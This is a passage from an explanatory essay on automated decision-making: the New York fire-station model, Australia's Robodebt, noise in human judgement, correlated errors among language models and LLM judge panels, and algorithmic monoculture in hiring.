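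Response time was a proxy for how well a station put out nearby fires. It left out the time crews spent finding the right building and a way in, the rescue of people trapped inside, and routine work such as checking hydrants. Suppose two stations each reach a fire in four minutes. One serves small houses, where the crew can start work at once. The other serves tall blocks, where finding the right flat and getting people out takes ten more minutes. The second station needs more firefighters to do the same job, even though its response time is the same.

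The model predicted that closing 34 of the city's busiest stations, many in the South Bronx, would not significantly worsen results. Fire and abandonment destroyed more than half of the housing in 44 of the area's census tracts during the decade. By 1977, a quarter of a million people had been displaced.

The Markup's evidence does not establish its claim that the algorithm was the crucial factor. The fire department attributed fewer than 7% of the fires to arson, which counts against the popular theories that landlords or tenants burned the buildings down. But the account does not compare the area with a similar district that kept its stations, and the housing losses include buildings that people abandoned. The evidence that response time was a poor measure is stronger than the evidence that the measure caused most of the destruction.

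Human discretion made the cuts less fair. When the model recommended closing a station in a politically influential neighbourhood, decision-makers often left it open to avoid a fight and made further cuts in areas that had already lost stations. Firefighters' unions sued, arguing that the cuts were racially motivated. The courts dismissed the case, accepting that the city had based its decisions on RAND's figures, although politics had partly shaped the closures.

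### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australian law bases benefits such as unemployment and student payments on what a person earns in each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used a different calculation to look for people it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps of the scheme, which became known as Robodebt:

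1. Take a person's annual employment income from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they don't show this, demand repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work to study. The Australian tax year starts in July, so tax records show an annual income of A$26,000. From January to June, the student claims benefits for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Dividing A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year gives an average of A$1,000, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits.

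Suppose, using invented rates to keep the sums simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would then have reduced each payment by A$300, so the supposed overpayment over 13 fortnights comes to A$3,900. The department could add a 10% recovery fee and bill the student A$4,290, even though the student owes nothing.

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment. The department averaged her income over the whole year. Her test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

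Averaging can also miss a real debt. Under the same invented rules, suppose someone receives benefits all year, earns A$800 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and reports no income. They have been overpaid by A$200 in each fortnight they earned money, or A$2,600 in total. But their average income is A$400 a fortnight, so the calculated debt is zero.

Averaging is exact only for people with steady incomes, and few recipients with earnings had steady incomes. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the royal commission on the scheme, reported on the blog Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, income was stable through the year for under 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on unemployment and student payments, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Of those with variable incomes, more than 80% had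 periods in which they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average. These patterns were predictable, because governments had spent decades encouraging people on benefits to take irregular work.

### What automation changed

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by Australia's acting ombudsman, describes how the process changed.

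| Period | Who did the work | Number of cases | Who had to find missing pay records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Staff | About 20,000 a year | The department, which could require employers to supply them |
| From July 2015 | Staff, using the new method by hand | 100,000 in total | The recipient |
| From September 2016 | Mostly software | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 | The recipient |

Earlier checks had found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff had time to investigate only the 20,000 or so that seemed most serious. The plan for 2016–17 covered about 39 times as many as staff had been investigating. Under the old process, an officer who doubted the figures could ask an employer when someone had actually worked. The department saved much of the cost by dropping that step, so the student in the example would have had to find old payslips to prove the debt wrong.

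The middle row casts doubt on the idea that people would have caught the mistake, because staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 cases before the software took over. A welfare officer could presumably see that a student had stopped work in December, but the new procedure no longer required anyone to find out, and staff discretion offers little protection when managers have designed the job so that it isn't needed.

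Software then made the method cheap enough to use on nearly everyone, but it also made the reasoning harder to follow. Many people who complained to the ombudsman hadn't realised that the department would average their income if they didn't enter it fortnight by fortnight. The first letters didn't include the phone number of the team that handled the reviews, and staff on the general lines couldn't always explain the system.

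### How the error survived an investigation

The ombudsman's report nevertheless found the debts accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time", meaning that the software correctly followed its own rules. This kind of check does not test whether the definition of a debt is right. Testing a classifier on labels made under the same instructions as its training labels has the same weakness.

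Critics had pointed out that about 20% of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing. Glenn replied that this was not an error rate, since the old manual process had produced a similar figure. The figure was also a poor measure of error because people who never found their payslips ended up with a debt and counted among the other 80%, however wrong the amount. Glenn noticed that averaging overstated some debts and understated others, but treated this mostly as a reason for clearer letters and more help with evidence.

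In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for ministers, and that another intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people referred to it.

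Robodebt therefore began as an error of definition, but it lasted more than four years even though people had noticed the error. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), records that an administrative tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for debts in numerous cases, while the government carried on with the scheme. As Alkhatib and Bernstein expect of human officials, tribunal members looked at individual cases and saw that the rule didn't fit. But an appeal corrects only one decision, so somebody still has to change the rule for everyone else.

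### How learned systems differ

Neither the fire model nor Robodebt learned from the cases it handled. Analysts built the fire model, and Robodebt used a division that anyone could do by hand. They are therefore evidence about automating a wrong definition, but they can't show what learning adds.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three kinds of automation in their textbook chapter. An agency can write existing rules into software, train a model to imitate officials' past decisions, or choose an outcome and train a model to find the rule that best predicts it. Only the last two involve learning. A model that imitates officials can reproduce their prejudices while looking objective. It can also match their decisions using the wrong criteria. For example, an essay-grading model might agree with teachers by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, without checking whether the argument makes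 sense.

One advantage of predicting an outcome over writing rules by committee is that the agency has to state what it is trying to predict. The chapter cites research on housing authorities that ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents. This seemed at odds with the basic purpose of housing assistance, and the authorities rarely explained it. An explicit target would have made the choice visible. But the target may be a poor proxy, and it is harder to combine several aims, such as need and fairness, in a single number.

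Courts in the United States use machine learning systems to help judges set bail by predicting whether a defendant will return for trial. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite research suggesting that such predictions could reduce jailing by 40% without increasing crime. They also cite researchers who found that these systems reproduced or worsened racial bias, recommending against bail disproportionately often for Black men. Judges are a flawed standard of comparison, since their past decisions often supply the training data. Many judges have resisted or worked around the recommendations, and whether this helps or harms defendants could depend on how good the model is.

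Errors in a learned rule are also harder to identify. Lawyers could compare Robodebt's formula with the legislation, and the government's own lawyers did. People subject to a trained classifier may have to experiment to find the error. When YouTube's system for deciding which videos could carry advertising began marking transgender creators' videos as sexually explicit, some creators removed the word "transgender" from their titles and changed nothing else. The advertising returned, which suggested that the word was responsible. Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more data would prevent such mistakes, because the way people discuss a subject keeps changing and a model learns only from past data.

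Keeping staff involved doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency, where caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into algorithms used in critical decisions. Faults in these systems made decisions less consistent and less reliable, although consistency is one of the main reasons for automating. Caseworkers also had to do extra work to repair the damage.

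### Who could object, and what they got

Robodebt is unusual in having an official count of the people it affected. According to Beach's judgment, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Nobody can give a comparable figure for the fire model, because it is unclear how many of the fires would have been contained if the stations had stayed open.

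How well people could object depended on their resources. In New York, influential residents could keep their station without going to court, while the unions sued and lost. In Australia, recipients could challenge a debt if they had the pay records, which might be several years old, and understood how the department had calculated it. YouTube creators could appeal or seek publicity, and the company eventually apologised for the system's errors.

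Alkhatib and Bernstein propose that a system should show people the cases it considers most similar to theirs, so that they can explain what makes theirs different. This could have helped a creator whose video about gender was grouped with sexually explicit ones. It would have done little for the student with the false debt, because the most similar cases would have been other people's false debts. Their other proposals, a reviewer independent of whoever made the original decision and a set process for compensation, suit Robodebt better.

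The government cancelled or refunded the debts raised under Robodebt, and a 2021 settlement added about A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, set up in 2022, then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million including costs. Of that, A$475 million is for compensation, and about 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to SBS.

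People who had money taken from them can accept a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the department collected, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them a loss. Others can ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027. The first individually assessed payments should follow in mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in 2015 could wait 13 years for full compensation.

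Australia has changed its laws and oversight since the Robodebt royal commission. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, judges that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Robodebt's history supports this concern. People had individual rights of appeal throughout, and they appealed and won, but the department kept sending out debts calculated the same way.

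## Measurements of how consistent and how correlated errors are

People often say that machines repeat the same mistake while humans make different ones. Robodebt fits this description fairly well, because the department's software made the same wrong calculation in every case while tribunal members kept rejecting that calculation. The difference matters because a second opinion can correct a mistake only if the second person or program doesn't share it.

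Measurements support only part of the claim. Professionals disagree with one another far more than their managers expect, but one person or company can be quite consistent. A language model may give different answers to the same question, yet models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### How much professionals disagree

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgement "noise" and recommend measuring it with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases separately and the auditors compare their answers. Nobody has to know the right answer, so audits are practical in fields like insurance and sentencing, but for the same reason they can't detect a mistake that all the professionals share.

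In one audit of an insurer, reported in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the premiums that two underwriters set for the same case differed by a median of 55%, and the assessments of two claims adjusters by a median of 43%. Quotes of $7,250 and $12,750, for example, differ by 55% of their average. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, reports that when Kahneman and colleagues asked 828 senior executives how much they expected expert judgements to vary, the median answer was 10%. In a study of criminal sentencing described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

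Experts don't always agree more after revising their estimates. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the disease risks of releasing a bird called the sihek. Their best guesses differed by between 94% and 151% on average, depending on the disease. After discussion and a second round of estimates, disagreement had risen for nine of 20 quantities, fallen for seven and stayed the same for four.

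Variation between people does not mean that each person judges at random. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article about radiotherapy, summarises how Kahneman and colleagues divide it up:

$$\text{system noise}^2=\text{level noise}^2+\text{pattern noise}^2$$

Level noise is the difference between generally harsh and lenient judges. Pattern noise comes from judges reacting differently to particular cases, as when one is harsh on burglars and another on fraudsters. It includes occasion noise, the effect of passing influences such as tiredness. According to Econlib, Kahneman and colleagues argue that pattern noise is the largest source of noise in many systems. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* points out that two judges who each follow a different fixed rule will disagree without any randomness.

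Some of a person's error changes from one occasion to the next. *Decision System Engineering* puts this share at 20% or more when people guess twice in a row, and at 49% or more when the guesses are three weeks apart. The rest is a personal bias, which only other people's judgements can average away. A defendant with a consistently harsh judge would therefore gain more from a new judge than from asking the same one to reconsider.

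### Discrimination that differs between employers

Companies can be consistent too. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications for each job. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. Applying to each company many times let the researchers separate company-wide patterns from the habits of individual managers.

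Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and applicants with Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. This gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For gender, the average gap was close to zero, but this average hides variation between companies. Some favoured men and others women, and the standard deviation was 2.7 points.

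Each company's racial gap persisted over time and across the country. The researchers doubt that screening software explains the differences between companies, because the gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran the hiring website. Because companies differed, a Black applicant rejected by one of the worst could expect better treatment elsewhere, although the results are consistent with none of the 108 companies favouring Black names.

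### How much of a model's error is inconsistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent AI models' errors are. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times, then used the bias and variance identity to split its error into a part that recurs and a part that changes between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error-incoherence:

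$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)}$$

The sums run over all the questions in a test. Suppose two models each score 50% on a test with four options per question. The first always gets the same half of the questions right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the rest. The second answers each question correctly on half of its attempts and picks a wrong option at random on the others. Under squared error, one of the measures the researchers used, the first model has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has an error-incoherence of two thirds.

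The tests covered science, general knowledge, AI safety, and coding problems from SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were much less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the question's difficulty can't fully explain the pattern. But the comparison doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because whatever makes an attempt run long may also lead to an unusual answer. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly improved consistency in every model except Sonnet 4.

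Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but less consistent or about the same on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small models learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point on a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the size of these models increased.

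Hägele and colleagues also report a survey of 15 people, first published in a 2023 blog post. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about errors because it records the impressions of only eleven raters, and because an organisation with conflicting goals may still make the same mistake every time.

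Small changes in a text can also alter a model's answer. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added the kind of filler words people use on social media to texts that language models were judging. A GPT model changed its verdict in about 2% of cases and a Llama model in about 12%, even though the Llama model was set to always choose its most likely output.

These findings are evidence against the idea that machines always err consistently, but they don't cover errors in the target itself. Hägele and colleagues define bias as distance from a given target, such as an answer key or a set of tests. A model that perfectly learns a wrong target, like the classifier that calls vans cars, therefore has no measured error.

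When the target is wrong, a good answer can also count as bias. Hägele and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified as one of their tasks, and believed that the tasks were not meaningfully misspecified. OpenAI soon found that some of the benchmark's tests reject working programs. Answer keys can also be noisy. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that noise in people's labels changed the estimated performance of both people and systems such as ChatGPT.

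Hägele and colleagues allow for wrong targets in their theory by writing bias as the sum of two parts, the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. Suppose these are 2 and 3, and the variance is 15. The total error is then $(2+3)^2+15=40$, of which variance makes up 38%. If a better model reduces the departure from the objective to 0 and the variance to 1, the total is $3^2+1=10$, and 90% of it comes from the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that real systems with badly specified objectives will develop this way as they become more capable.

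### Mistakes that different models share

A model whose answers vary can still tend to make the same mistakes as other models. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

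Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company or used the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had no such connection. This may be partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and an accurate model may choose only the plausible ones when it makes a mistake.

When one model grades another, shared errors raise the grade, because the judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Developers sometimes use a panel of different models to avoid depending on one judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much such a panel adds. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

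If the panel has $k$ judges and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and to one if their errors are perfectly correlated. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

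The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error rates but made errors independently. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using an algorithm that estimates each judge's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Results were similar on two other sets of sentences and on a task that asked which of two answers was better.

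Choosing judges from different companies helped little. In each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar, reducing the panel to 1.9 effective votes.

People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less than the models' are. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority view of the same annotators was the standard of correctness. Some of the models' errors may therefore reflect a different definition. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes were pairs wrongly labelled as contradictory, so the models may share a broader definition of contradiction than the annotators used.

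### When every employer uses the same model

Shared errors matter most to someone who needs only one favourable decision. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the person is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10. The middle row of the table shows a partial overlap, in which 5% of applicants trigger a fault that all five models share and each employer's other errors are independent.

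| How the errors overlap | Average wrong rejections per applicant | Wrongly rejected at least once | Wrongly rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half of each employer's errors shared | 0.5 | 28% | 1 in 20 |
| One shared model | 0.5 | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Separate audits of each employer would find the same 10% error rate in every row. With a shared model, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but those who are get rejected by every employer. The partial overlap is nearly as bad in this respect as the single model.

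Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got none. Some applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these exclusions were mistakes.

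In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined which job applicants models exclude. They gave ten openly available models a vacancy and two applicant profiles and asked which applicant to call for an interview. They then changed the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

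The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the later stages of training that include learning to follow instructions. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before to 17.3% after. Much of this rise probably came from the models agreeing more about applicants' qualifications, which isn't an error. But the rate also varied between demographic versions of the same profiles, from 12.2% to 21.7%. It averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training.

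Post-training made exclusion more unequal in absolute terms but less unequal in relative terms. Before post-training, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3%. Afterward, the gap between the highest and lowest rates had grown from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them had fallen from nearly three to less than two.

All ten post-trained models penalised older applicants, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. The US employers in Kline and colleagues' study had an average age penalty of 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between companies. The penalties aren't directly comparable, because the models had to choose between two short profiles, while the employers received full applications and could contact as many people as they liked. The largest model had only 35 billion parameters, so companies that use leading models might get different results.

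### The argument over monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out a formal theory in 2021. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

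An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A shared model ranks the outstanding candidate top 60% of the time, while each firm's own judgement does so 50% of the time. When the outstanding candidate is not ranked top, second and last place are equally likely.

If both firms use the model, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 80% of the time. If both use their own judgement, the figure is 81.25%, because the firm that chooses later assesses the remaining candidates independently. Yet each firm does better by using the model, whatever the other does. Adopting it raises a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate from 41% to 47.5% if the other firm uses its own judgement, and from 37.5% to 40% if the other firm already uses the model.

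Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, they argue that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work if the number of jobs is fixed. When 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. The person a shared algorithm ranks second will lose the first job but get the next one.

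This is a good objection to applying the five-employer example to hiring. The example assumes that each employer hires everyone who passes, so making the errors independent creates extra places. That assumption is more realistic for bank accounts or welfare benefits than for jobs.

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, who gets them can still vary. Hedden and Raghavan find that monoculture can make it more or less likely that a whole social group is shut out, depending on what one assumes about the algorithms. Bone and colleagues found that models tended to disfavour the same age group, which is relevant to this question.

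Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, and found advantages for applicants when every firm used the same model. Those the model ranked highly got several offers and could choose among them, so the people who found work tended to get jobs they preferred. Applying widely also helped less. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when every firm used the same model. But the best applicants were less likely to be hired when firms shared a model than when they used different ones.

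Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture wastes information. Different algorithms can correct each other's mistakes, and they may give unusual candidates a chance, which employers can learn from. Combining many algorithms into one could restore at least the error correction, but it is unclear whether this would be practical.

Cohen and colleagues studied how to get varied models from limited data. If a method misjudges a particular person with probability $q$, and $t$ models each learn from a separate sample, all of them misjudge that person with probability $q^t$. Training repeatedly on the same sample helps if the mistake came from randomness in training, but not if the sample was unrepresentative.

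Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants has an unusual career that makes them well qualified, and all employers' models learn from the same 1,000 records. The chance that the records include no such person is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. With 5,000 records, it falls below 1%. Adding records helps only if the labels are right. If managers had rejected everyone with such a career, the models would learn from the extra records to reject them too.

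### Whether a consistent error is easier to repair

A repeatable mistake is easier to study. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares two studies that Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote, an early experiment with fictitious CVs and Obermeyer and colleagues' study of an algorithm that predicted medical costs. The CV experiment found that CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more calls, but it took months of sending faxes and waiting for employers to call. To study the algorithm, the researchers only had to examine how it scored a large number of patients.

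If employers contact about 24% of applicants, with a racial gap of 2.1 points, researchers would need roughly 6,500 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair of applications that differ only in the name can show that the name changed the output. Measuring how often this happens takes more cases.

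Language models' answers vary, which makes the models harder to test, so Bone and colleagues ran every version of a profile 20 times, for a total of 121,600 queries per model. The final run took only about 24 hours of computing on a single graphics processor, so this was still far easier than sending applications to employers.

Mullainathan also argues that software is easier to change than people are. The researchers and the manufacturer had already built a prototype that reduced the medical algorithm's bias, while training people to overcome implicit bias seemed to have a modest effect at best. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein add that using algorithms requires people to be specific, which exposes trade-offs between competing values. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue in favour of monoculture that it is simpler to trace an outcome to one algorithm than to the interaction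 of many.

Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes a camp that opposes this argument and thinks AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions, however well someone repairs it. Mullainathan also made his claim conditional on "proper regulation", which he said did not yet exist. Such regulation would require companies to keep the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and would need a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine that data.

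These conditions seem to have mattered in past cases. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the cost algorithm's data, and the algorithm's manufacturer cooperated. Robodebt's formula was simpler and easier to correct, but the department kept using it despite early legal doubts.

Later research has also made it easier to trace human discrimination to particular companies. Mullainathan noted that the early CV experiment could detect bias on average but couldn't identify the firms responsible. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method by which only about one of them should be a false positive. Those companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers also found much smaller racial gaps at companies with more centralised recruitment, which suggests that a company's procedures may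 affect discrimination even if its managers' attitudes are hard to change.

### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging several judgements is a common way to reduce inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged up to 32 at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

The same thing happens when people or different models share a definition. Let $b$ be the bias that all $k$ judges have in common, $\sigma^2$ the variance of each judgement around the shared average, and $\rho$ the correlation between two judges' deviations from it. The mean squared error of the averaged judgement is

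$$b^2+\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks only the last term. Suppose an insurer's manual leaves out flood damage, so premiums that should be $12,000 average $10,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000. One underwriter's root-mean-square error is about $2,830. Averaging the premiums set by 100 independent underwriters reduces it to $2,010. If the underwriters' deviations had a correlation of 0.39, similar to that between the errors of Kohli's judges, it would fall only to about $2,360.

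Averaging more underwriters' quotes could not bring the error below $2,000, because all the underwriters follow the same manual. In a noise audit, two averages of 100 independent quotes each would differ little, which could give the insurer false confidence. Correcting the manual would reduce the typical error of a single underwriter to $2,000 and the typical error of an average of 100 quotes to $200.
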